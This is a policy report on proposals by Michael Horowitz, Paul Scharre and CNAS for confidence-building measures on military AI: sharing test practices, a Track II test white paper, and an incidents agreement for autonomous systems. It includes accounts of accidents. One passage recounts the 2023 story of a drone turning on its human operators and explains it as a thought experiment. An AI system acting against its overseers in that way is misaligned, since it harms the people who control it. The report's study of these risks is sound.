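# Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and CNAS on sharing test practices for military AI

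## How poorly tested military AI could lead to unintended conflict

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) for military artificial intelligence are steps that rival states could take to keep an accident or a misreading involving AI from starting a war. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, set out a range of such steps with colleagues in 2020 and 2021. These include openness about how militaries test AI and an agreement on how autonomous military systems behave when they meet another state's forces. Both address the worry that rivals, each afraid of falling behind, will deploy AI systems in tense areas before anyone knows how they will behave there.

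### The authors and their texts

Both men have worked at the Pentagon on the technology they write about. Scharre led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Horowitz worked there before the texts came out and returned afterward. He was the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, serving from 2022 to 2024, according to the introduction to his *Perry World House Q&A* (2024).

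The earliest text is an article in the journal *Orbis*, *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney (2020) proposed confidence-building measures (CBMs) as one model for managing the risks of military AI and warned that the Cold War versions would need adapting. Two more texts appeared on 12 January 2021, eight days before Joe Biden took office. Horowitz and Kahn's *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (2021) was a short piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* aimed at the new president. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a long report by Scharre and Horowitz, grew out of workshops in Washington, Oxford and Stanford and has the fullest account of the danger. Scharre and Horowitz describe their measures to offer preliminary ideas for study "rather than to specifically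 advocate for any of these options", and CNAS itself takes no position on policy.

Scharre and Horowitz use the scholar Marie-France Desjardins's four categories of CBMs: information-sharing and communication, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963 belongs to the first category, and their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement belongs mostly to the "rules of the road". CBMs differ from arms control agreements, under which states give up researching, building, fielding or using some weapon. A CBM generally leaves states their weapons and is meant to keep those weapons from causing a war by mistake. The distinction is a little blurred, since a limit on where forces may operate is also a restraint.

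Test and evaluation (T&E), which engineers often call TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), checks whether a military system does what it should, before and after it enters service. Machine learning makes this harder because a system's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from written rules that people can read. For rare events, such as a nuclear attack, there is hardly any data to train or test on. A 2019 RAND Corporation study, cited in Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

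Track II dialogues are talks between experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. Such talks on military AI were already under way in 2021. They are easy to hold because they commit nobody to anything, which is also why Scharre and Horowitz expect only modest gains from them.

### From fear of falling behind to shortened tests

The chain of events in the CNAS report begins with what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes its rivals less safe, and they respond. If commanders have an AI system of uncertain reliability and believe the other side is about to field something similar, they have a reason to cut testing short. The other side sees or suspects this and does the same. This can happen even if neither side is ahead, as long as each believes the other will not wait. Scharre and Horowitz call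 the result a "race to the bottom" on safety, and they expect the pressure to be strongest just before and during a war.

Horowitz and Scharre draw their evidence partly from industry. They write that competition to reach the market first appears to have worsened the risk of accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots, citing press reports on Uber's rivalry with Google and Boeing's rush to compete with Airbus by launching the 737 MAX. These cases make it plausible that an organisation will rush even when it has strong reasons to fear a crash, but they do not show that an army would. An army has no sales to lose, which removes one reason to rush, but it also tolerates accidents that would ruin a company. Scharre notes that more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020.

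His own military example is more relevant. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused the April 2000 crash that killed 19. The case supports the link between skipped tests and deaths in military programmes. It does not show that international rivalry leads militaries to skip tests, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. The Osprey was also not an AI system.

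Horowitz has since given more space to the counterargument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he writes that "militaries want their systems to work" and that modern forces test strictly, so doubts about validating AI have slowed its adoption in the United States. He places the greatest danger in a middle period, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to field an algorithm but researchers have not yet made it reliable. He expects accidents to become rarer if the technology matures quickly, and commanders to judge it unready if it matures slowly. His article is mainly about nuclear forces, where militaries are most cautious, and the argument is probably weaker for cheap drones.

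American policy has moved in the direction Horowitz and Scharre feared. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy for the department. He told commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and asked for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. In a speech that month, he said the department now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

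In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), which also quoted former officials who thought safety might not suffer. A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the congressional watchdog GAO, reported more concern among the remaining staff. They told auditors that they had too many programmes, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The office's 173 programmes were of all kinds, however, and Hegseth justified the cut by redundancy, not by a race with China. Official policy therefore reflects a fear of being slow, and the reduction in oversight is documented, but it is still an inference that any AI system has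 been fielded under-tested because of a rival. That inference also covers only the American side, while a race requires both sides to respond to each other.

### Whether there is an "AI arms race"

Hegseth's strategy refers to "the AI arms race" as a fact. In 2021, Scharre and Horowitz thought such talk was overblown. Military spending on AI was modest, and it seemed to them that militaries were adopting AI as a routine new technology, much as they had adopted computers and networks for decades.

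Scharre made the case in detail a few months later. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race requires competition between two or more rivals to drive abnormal growth in their military budgets. Wallace counted growth above 10 percent a year as abnormal, compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Even doubling that would have raised total defence spending by less than one percent. The estimate is now old, and the 2026 strategy gives no newer total, so the "arms race" label may fit better today than it did then.

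The risk of unintended conflict depends less on whether there is an AI arms race than on whether leaders believe there is one. Scharre advised states to avoid claiming to be in an AI arms race, because the claim gives others a reason to take shortcuts. By that reasoning, the claim does harm even when it is accurate.

### From a brittle machine to an act nobody wanted

Scharre and Horowitz next imagine the rushed system deployed in a tense area, such as the South China Sea or the border between India and Pakistan, where rival forces meet regularly without being at war. AI systems are often brittle, meaning they work well in the conditions they were built for and fail abruptly outside them. A human officer can work with an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," but an autonomous system, which carries out some tasks without a human directing each action, follows its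 programming even when the programming no longer makes sense. Straying across a border may be enough to cause trouble, even if the system doesn't fire on anyone.

Better testing removes only part of this danger. A system can pass every test, work as designed, and still do something its commander would not have wanted from a person in the same situation, because nobody foresaw that situation. The CNAS report therefore includes measures for behaviour in the field as well as for testing.

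Two such systems may also react to each other and start a conflict that neither side intended. The comparison is with financial markets, where trading programs reacting to one another have produced "flash crashes", sudden plunges in price that no trader intended. The crashes are good evidence that programs which are harmless alone can interact badly. They are weaker evidence about war, because trades complete in milliseconds, while Scharre and Horowitz expect that in most cases people would still decide how to answer an incident. On the other hand, regulators can automatically halt trading when prices move too fast, and no regulator has that authority over two navies.

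Language models now take open-ended instructions in ordinary words, plan the steps and carry them out as agents, so Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 statement that even the most advanced AI had "no ability to understand broad guidance" is out of date. The Department of War has a project to use such agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

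This weakens the link but does not eliminate it. A system that understands an order may still judge a standoff badly. People also tend to stop checking machines as they improve, a habit known as automation bias, which Horowitz considers most dangerous when confidence in a technology exceeds its performance. His example is from 2003, when misplaced trust in the system Patriot missile batteries used to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire. Many of the aircraft over a battlefield are also cheap drones trained to recognise a few kinds of object, and the 2021 description still fits them.

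### Reading the act, and calling the machine back

If an autonomous vessel fired on another country's patrol boat, that country's government would have to decide whether the attack was a deliberate signal or a fault. Governments already faced this problem with human crews, who sometimes exceed their orders. Autonomy adds the possibility that no human intended the act, and outsiders cannot see how autonomous the vessel was. Horowitz points out that an accident is hard to prove when the cause is software. The proof would presumably lie in code and logs that a military would be reluctant to show a rival, and a state that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. This difficulty does not depend on how capable the AI is, so progress in AI since 2021 has done little to reduce it.

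Finally, militaries may be unable to recall autonomous systems. They want autonomy partly so that a vehicle can carry on when it loses contact with its controllers, but a vehicle out of contact cannot receive an order to stop. It might break a ceasefire that its own leaders had agreed to. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled slowly. The battle shows how fighting can continue after a decision to end it, though not how a war begins by accident. The soldiers in it were human, but Scharre and Horowitz argue that autonomous systems could revive the same problem, which radio had mostly solved. The problem is more serious for systems that can operate for longer. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it lands within minutes, while an uncrewed submarine might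 patrol for months.

### Accidents since 2021

No accident on the public record since 2021 appears to fit the whole chain from poorly tested AI to unintended conflict. The closest case technically happened in Ukraine on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had sent the drone towards its target area, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), The Insider's summary of *New York Times* reporting. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) says it was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall and exploded first. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) adds that investigators found no antenna and no link to an operator in the wreckage.

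An experimental system was in use, it missed, and nobody could have called it back. The other steps toward unintended conflict are absent, because Russia was already at war and meant to attack the site, and Ukraine did not have to work out who wanted the strike. This kind of autonomy can also be more constrained. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by a human.

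The US Navy has had accidents that better fit the start of the chain. In a test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled, and while officials worked on a software glitch, a second one ran into it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported. In another test a few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat ended up in the water. Human error also played a part, according to TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025). These immature systems failed during trials in home waters, where a navy should want to discover such faults. The same collision with a Chinese patrol boat would have begun the chain of events that Scharre and Horowitz describe.

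In 2023 a US Air Force officer's account of a drone turning on the humans in charge of it spread around the world as news. This better-known case does not count as an example because the officer was describing a thought experiment, as Demarest (2023) explained in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*.

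## Sharing how military AI is tested

The CNAS report contains four measures against the race to the bottom on safety: public statements that testing matters, published test and evaluation (T&E) processes, international T&E standards, and joint civilian research on AI safety. None requires a state to hand over a weapon's code or test results.

### Public statements

The mildest measure is for national leaders to say publicly that military AI must pass demanding tests, either together in a formal statement or individually. Doing so reveals no technical information. Scharre and Horowitz expect other governments to follow the example, and they think officials who want more testing could cite their leaders' words against colleagues who want to move faster. The statements would be more credible if the state also invested heavily in its testing institutions.

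One objection is that accidents are part of inventing anything, so leaders who dwell on testing may discourage experiments. Scharre and Horowitz reply that engineers find problems through experiments and tests, and that militaries want weapons that work in any case. They grant that the balance may shift in wartime, when delay does more harm. They also note that a government could praise testing in public and neglect it in private. This is probably the more serious problem for a confidence-building measure, because praising testing takes little effort and a suspicious rival has good reason to discount it.

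### Public procedures and secret results

A state could give rivals more information by publishing its test and evaluation processes for military AI while keeping secret what particular systems can do. Scharre and Horowitz model this on US legal weapons reviews, in which military lawyers check whether troops could lawfully use a new weapon. The US Army publishes its review procedure in Army Regulation 27-53, but the government keeps its reviews of individual weapons internal. For AI, a state might publish who approves a system and what kinds of test it must pass, but withhold the system's test scores, its training data and the conditions in which it fails.

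Publishing test practices could reduce accidents, since a military with poor methods could copy better ones. It could also reassure rivals, because a government that knows its rival has a slow and strict approval process has less reason to fear that the rival will field something first. Reassurance is the weaker effect because it depends on trust that the rival follows its published procedure, while a military can learn from a procedure even if its publisher ignores it. Someone who reads the Army's regulation learns what a legal review should contain, but not whether the lawyers did it well or whether anybody listened to them, and the same would be true of AI tests.

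Scharre and Horowitz think the United States would accept this measure more readily than an intrusive one because it extends a norm the country already promotes. The drawback, they say, is that if the measure works, adversaries would also learn to design good tests and could then field more effective weapons.

### Common standards and civilian research

States could go further and agree on what counts as good T&E for military AI. Each would disclose the standard it accepts without revealing its systems or test results. Scharre and Horowitz concede that nobody could enforce or verify such standards. They see the standards as a focal point for like-minded states, building on civilian efforts such as the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They expect the benefits and downsides to be small, but again worry about making an adversary's systems more reliable.

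An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, lists the European Union, NATO and two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, among the organizations working on verifiable AI testing. These organizations are not well suited to agreements between rival militaries, because NATO's members are already allies and ISO and IEC write standards mainly for industry.

Joint research on AI safety would exclude the military, and civilian scientists from rival states would share their findings but not weapons designs or military data. In the CNAS report, Scharre and Horowitz compare this to the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The habit of working together seems to matter to them about as much as the findings. They worry that knowledge about AI is general-purpose. A method that stops a delivery robot from misreading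 a foggy street might also help a missile find its target in fog. They suggest choosing research topics carefully, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### The risk of helping an adversary

Scharre and Horowitz raise this objection themselves, and repeat it when discussing published processes, standards and joint research. Testing reduces accidents by making a weapon do what its owner wants, which also makes it more effective in war.

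An example with invented numbers shows what a government would have to weigh. Suppose a country called North is deciding whether to share test methods with its rival, South, for the next ten years. Without sharing, South's AI will cause ten accidental crises, each with a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a war, for an average of 0.10 accidental wars. With sharing, it will cause six crises, for an average of 0.06 wars. There is also a 5 percent chance that South will start a war on purpose. In any war with South, North's losses will be 100 units if South's weapons are poorly tested and 120 if they are well tested.

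| Invented figures | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental wars, on average | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Deliberate wars, on average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cost of one war to North | 100 | 120 |
| Expected cost to North | 15.0 | 13.2 |

The expected harm is the number of wars of both kinds multiplied by the harm from one war. On these figures, North should share. If the chance of a deliberate war were 20 percent, the expected harm would be 30 without sharing and 31.2 with it, so North should not share. The expected harm is the same either way when the chance of deliberate war is 14 percent. Sharing therefore looks best between states that might start a war by accident but are unlikely to choose one. But the states whose forces meet most often in disputed areas may also be the most likely to fight on purpose.

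The example leaves out several things a real government would care about. South might be more willing to attack once it trusted its weapons, which would be a reason not to share. But South might have worked out good test methods by itself, in which case North would give away little by sharing. North might also learn something in return.

Scharre and Horowitz partly answer this by suggesting that states share high-level information about their procedures and withhold the techniques that would help an adversary test better. In the example, this would bring the cost of a war back down from 120 towards 100. It would presumably also bring the number of accidental crises back up from six towards ten, since the withheld techniques are the ones that catch faults. South would still be reassured, because it can learn that North's approval process takes two years without learning how to run it. Scharre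 and Horowitz do not estimate the size of any of these effects. They say that states would need to weigh an adversary's unsafe systems against its more effective ones, but they do not say which matters more.

### Nuclear safety as a precedent

Rivals have shared safety knowledge in a more dangerous field, nuclear technology. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker (2026) recounts that the United States and China began scientific cooperation after their political opening in the early 1970s and soon extended it to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. China, a latecomer, was eager to learn, and the United States, which led in all these areas, was eager to resume work that the revolution of 1949 had interrupted.

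In 2016 the two countries opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still meet, and in July 2026 they met at the centre.

This history makes it harder to argue that a leading power would never teach safety to a nuclear-armed competitor. It is weaker evidence on the trade-off, because better alarms at a civil nuclear site protect the material there without making a warhead more accurate, whereas better tests of an AI targeting system improve the weapon itself. The cooperation also began while the United States and China were aligning against the Soviet Union, and China is not a latecomer in AI. The end of official engagement is a bad sign for CBMs, which states need most when relations are poor, though it is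 mildly encouraging that the experts kept meeting.

### The white paper of December 2024

Unofficial experts have tried something similar for military AI. In December 2024 a group of Americans, Chinese, Indians and Europeans completed a white paper on test and evaluation after nearly two years of discussion and revision in a Track II dialogue. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the white paper and describes the aim of finding out whether the delegations could agree on any principles and practices. Earlier meetings had included academics and former officials, some of them from Russia, with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, computer science, business and law.

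DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) covers what appears to be the same series of talks. One participant was Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Around 2020 the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and it later moved on to testing. In one role-play, a weapon from one country killed a pilot from another because of a faulty algorithm. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country had already done a great deal of work on safety and openness. A former US official thought this persuaded the Chinese side that general principles were not enough.

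The finished text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, lists 22 practices. Ten concern design and development, including planning tests from the beginning, using data as close as possible to real operating conditions, and testing again before each move to a different environment. Testers should also find out how far human operators can supervise a system in the field. For generative AI, errors in weapon control and critical decision aids must stay within "negligible limits" specified by the military.

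Five practices concern deployment. Testers should examine the whole system as well as its parts. Red teams, who play the attacker, should look for errors the designers did not anticipate. Systems that keep learning after deployment need special care because they may drift into untested states.

The last seven practices cover standards, incidents and confidence-building. Some are brief, such as the advice to draw on civilian standards, consider what role the United Nations should have, and proceed cautiously until states have more experience. Three directly concern openness between rivals.

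Governments should talk to one another about what they have learned from developing and deploying military AI, including about incidents and how testing reduces the risk of them. They should also consider training programmes on testing that include technical, military, political and legal experts. The white paper does not specify who would talk to whom, or how often.

The practice on investigations is more novel. Under it, governments and international agencies would consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" with military AI, whether in exercises or in operations. The standards might cover which incidents call for an inquiry, how investigators get access to classified information, how the system's owner repairs the fault, and how much the owner tells others. They address the difficulty of proving a software accident. The former official in DefenseScoop's account wanted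 some assurance that a country would not put a weapon back into the field until it had fixed the cause, but doubted that China would let American investigators in. The white paper leaves open whether an inquiry should extend beyond the country concerned; if it does not, the victim's government has to trust the state whose weapon did the damage.

States should release "aspects of their processes and approaches" to testing. Where national security permits, they should consider publishing their documentation standards, their legal review procedures, and their criteria for deciding how strict a test should be and how severe an accident is. This fits the model of making procedures public and keeping results secret, but the criteria would be unusually informative because a rival could infer from them how much risk a military is prepared to accept.

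Agreement among these experts does not prove that their governments agree, or that any military tests its weapons this way. The experts may also understand the same text differently. Shanahan recalled that the two sides had misunderstood each other about what a lethal autonomous weapon was until they wrote down their definitions, and that where Americans wrote "system" the Chinese might write "platform".

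The white paper also sets no acceptable error rate, a subject that caused tension in the talks. A Chinese official once proposed a "75% safety level" and, when the startled Americans asked about the other 25 percent, answered that it might mean one dead American. He may have been joking. Agreeing that testing should be rigorous is easier than agreeing on when a weapon has passed. The talks were connected to government on at least the American side, whose team met Pentagon officials before the session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards.

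### What the United States publishes, and what it has cut

The Pentagon already publishes some of its test procedures. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in the same month as the white paper, sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set hidden from the developers. It shares no examples with the others and includes unfamiliar conditions, so a model cannot pass by memorising the answers. A Chinese engineer could copy this arrangement from the manual without learning what any American test set contains. Copying it would help China little, since civilian AI researchers also hold back test data.

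In a guidebook, the Department of Defense (2025) tells programmes to involve testers early and to keep evaluating a model as its developers refine it, much as the white paper recommends. The resemblance may only reflect common professional opinion and is not evidence that the talks influenced the Pentagon. The guidebook does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because the test procedures for them were not mature. This is a large gap, since many of the new commercial models that Hegseth wants in use quickly are generative.

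In February 2023 the United States also issued the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Endorsing states undertake to subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing" throughout its life. They should check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning, and be able to disengage or deactivate any system that behaves in unintended ways. By March 2024, 53 other countries had signed, and representatives of 46 governments met near Washington to discuss putting the principles into practice, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024).

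The declaration combines a public statement with modest openness. Its signatories promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and each decides what is appropriate. Another clause requires design methods and data sources to be transparent, but only to a state's own defence personnel. The declaration is not legally binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it, so its commitments apply mostly among states that have little reason to fear one another's AI. The newsletter Geopolitechs reported in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* that the United States and China stayed out of a later declaration on the subject.

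In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office that wrote the 2024 manual by more than half. He said the cut would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). His order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had often supplied expertise its staff lacked, as the watchdog group POGO notes in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded think tank that supported the office, then received notice that all its tasks for the office were over, CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

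These cuts affect oversight more than the tests themselves, which the armed services' own agencies plan and run. But they still weaken the signal to other governments. Scharre and Horowitz wanted public statements about testing to come with investment in the institutions that do it, and a rival can now read both the American manual and the news that the office that wrote it has lost most of its staff.

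In August 2026 the Pentagon went further and scrapped its public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The legal weapons review model would allow this, since it requires only the procedure to be public. But the reports were one of the few ways outsiders, including rivals, could check whether the Pentagon was following its own procedures.

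## An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems

Testing cannot cover every situation in which rival forces meet, so in the CNAS report Scharre and Horowitz also propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to set rules for these encounters. They model it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, and on prize law, the old rules for attacking and seizing ships in wartime.

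### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly flew low over each other's ships, bumped them and pretended to attack them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea while passing close to the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing everyone aboard the bomber. Moscow accepted an American proposal for talks in late 1970, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the two sides needed only two rounds to reach an agreement. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it on 25 May 1972.

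Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes the rules article by article. Ships had to stay well clear of one another, and a ship watching another had to keep far enough away not to endanger it. Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on a ship's bridge. Pilots had to be careful when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. Each side had to give advance notice of any planned actions on the high seas that might endanger ships or aircraft. The United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

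The two navies met every year to discuss complaints. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes what happened in 1980, soon after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. That April the Americans complained of repeated violations against the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Officials in Washington considered postponing the annual meeting, but a legal adviser argued that the meeting was where they could seek redress. The delegation went to Moscow, skipped the more lavish entertainment and raised the incidents.

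In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans brought up a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

Pedrozo, citing an article by the retired admiral Eric McVadon, writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. It is hard to know how much of the fall the agreement caused, because relations between the two governments were also improving in 1972. Lehman's account is better evidence of the agreement's effect, because relations were poor in 1983 and he described particular practices that changed after a complaint. But he was praising an arrangement that his own navy ran.

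The incidents never stopped completely. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, its navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery work, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book, Bogart reports more than 300 incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet Union ended. American and Russian officers held one in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

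### Prize law

Prize law began in the 12th century, and European states developed it most fully between the 15th and the 19th. It governed which ships the captains of warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy shipping) could attack, how ships should identify themselves, when captains could seize cargo and how they should keep captured crews safe. Captains needed these rules because they could not ask their governments for instructions at sea. Scharre and Horowitz see a similar problem in a drone that has lost contact with its operators.

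The comparison with prize law is useful because the 1972 agreement was for crews who could radio their superiors. But a captain out of contact could still use judgement when a rule didn't quite fit, and a brittle autonomous system may not be able to. Rules for autonomous systems would therefore have to be more precise than prize law was.

### What the agreement would contain

Scharre and Horowitz mostly do not specify the rules of behaviour. As an invented example, two states might agree that an uncrewed boat must stay 500 metres from any crewed warship and turn away when warned by radio. The agreement need not be legally binding, but Scharre and Horowitz think states would probably have to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

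States could also tell each other when they planned to send autonomous systems into disputed areas. Their militaries would consult regularly, as the American and Soviet navies did, and perhaps have a hotline for incidents in progress. If a boat strayed across a boundary, its owner could then contact the other side before they decided how to respond, and explain that the boat was lost. The other side might not believe this, because software accidents are hard to prove.

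A rule about software would be very hard to check, because outsiders cannot see a vehicle's code and its owner can change the code after an inspection. But a rival's radar can show whether a boat stayed 500 metres away, which is probably the best argument for regulating behaviour instead. Still, good behaviour in a hundred ordinary encounters does not show what a brittle system will do in an unusual one.

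Scharre and Horowitz want the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state hurts itself by breaking them. Their examples come from the laws of war. Killing soldiers who surrender gives the enemy a reason to fight to the end, and faking surrenders teaches the enemy to ignore real ones. They also compare the rules to driving on the right, which drivers do to avoid a crash even when no police are watching. Self-enforcement works less well between a cheap drone and a destroyer, because the drone's owner loses little in a collision.

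They also suggest a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous system fires only if someone fires at it first. A state could announce this on its own. If every state did the same and every system worked, no autonomous system would fire the first shot. Waiting is also easier to accept for an uncrewed vehicle, since the first hit may destroy the machine but doesn't kill a crew.

The posture depends on the system correctly detecting when it is under attack. Suppose two rival fleets have 1,000 meetings a year, and each vehicle falsely detects an attack once in 10,000 meetings. Because either vehicle can make this error, an accidental exchange of fire would happen about once every five years. If the error were ten times as common, it would happen about twice a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why rules of behaviour do not replace testing.

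### Marking systems and keeping them out of certain areas

States could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. Scharre and Horowitz compare this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. Unlike the missiles, a light that means "autonomous" is only a claim by the owner, who may have a reason to lie. Degrees of autonomy are also hard to define, especially for a vehicle that switches between modes. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, and a foreign officer looking at a coloured light would know much less. Scharre and Horowitz warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

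States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that several countries claim. But incidents are most dangerous where states disagree about who owns the territory, and a government that withdraws its drones from such a place may seem to be giving up its claim. Scharre and Horowitz expect such limits to work best where states already agree that an area is in dispute and have ways to keep their forces apart, but some of the places that most need limits don't meet these conditions.

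### The drone lost over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). American operators had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied that its fighters had touched the drone, and the Modern War Institute considered it unclear whether the pilots had meant to hit it.

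Operators were controlling the drone remotely, so this was not an AI accident, but it does show a gap in the old rules. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer at CNAS, argues that dumping fuel on the drone and flying in front of it would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), he calls for the rules to cover uncrewed vehicles too.

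If the proposed agreement had covered this encounter, the United States could have complained without showing Russia any code, because the drone had filmed the fighters. A hotline would have let each side ask what the other intended. Advance notice would probably not have helped, since the pilots were harassing an aircraft they had already found. Marking the drone would probably not have helped either, unless the pilots had mistaken it for something else. An off-limits area would have prevented the collision by keeping the drone away, but the United States would have had to give up flights it considered lawful.

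The shoot-second posture would have been the hardest part to apply. This drone was unarmed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023). The programmers of an armed autonomous aircraft would have had to decide beforehand whether dumped fuel or a broken propeller counted as an attack. If so, the aircraft might have shot at a crewed fighter because of a pilot's mistake; otherwise, Russian pilots could have kept destroying drones this way.

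Shugart doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the collision. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), he writes that nothing stops a state from breaking an agreement if it wants to. Moscow later gave the two pilots medals, which suggests it did not regard their conduct as a mistake. A rule might still have made the complaint clearer. The collision did not lead to fighting between the two countries, perhaps partly because no one died.

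### Why states might break the rules

Prize law failed in the First World War. Submarines were very effective against merchant ships, but a submarine that surfaced to follow the rules risked being attacked. Governments did not adapt the rules, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that a rule will not last if obeying it means giving up a weapon's main advantage. A rule requiring underwater drones to broadcast their position may have the same problem, since the drones would no longer be hidden. The gap for submarines in the 1972 agreement suggests that navies would resist it.

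The American record with China is less encouraging than the record with the Soviet Union. In 1998 the two countries agreed to hold regular consultations on military safety at sea. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* dismisses this as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking". The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the American side kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported that China had a similar objection to a Soviet-style agreement. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for eleven days.

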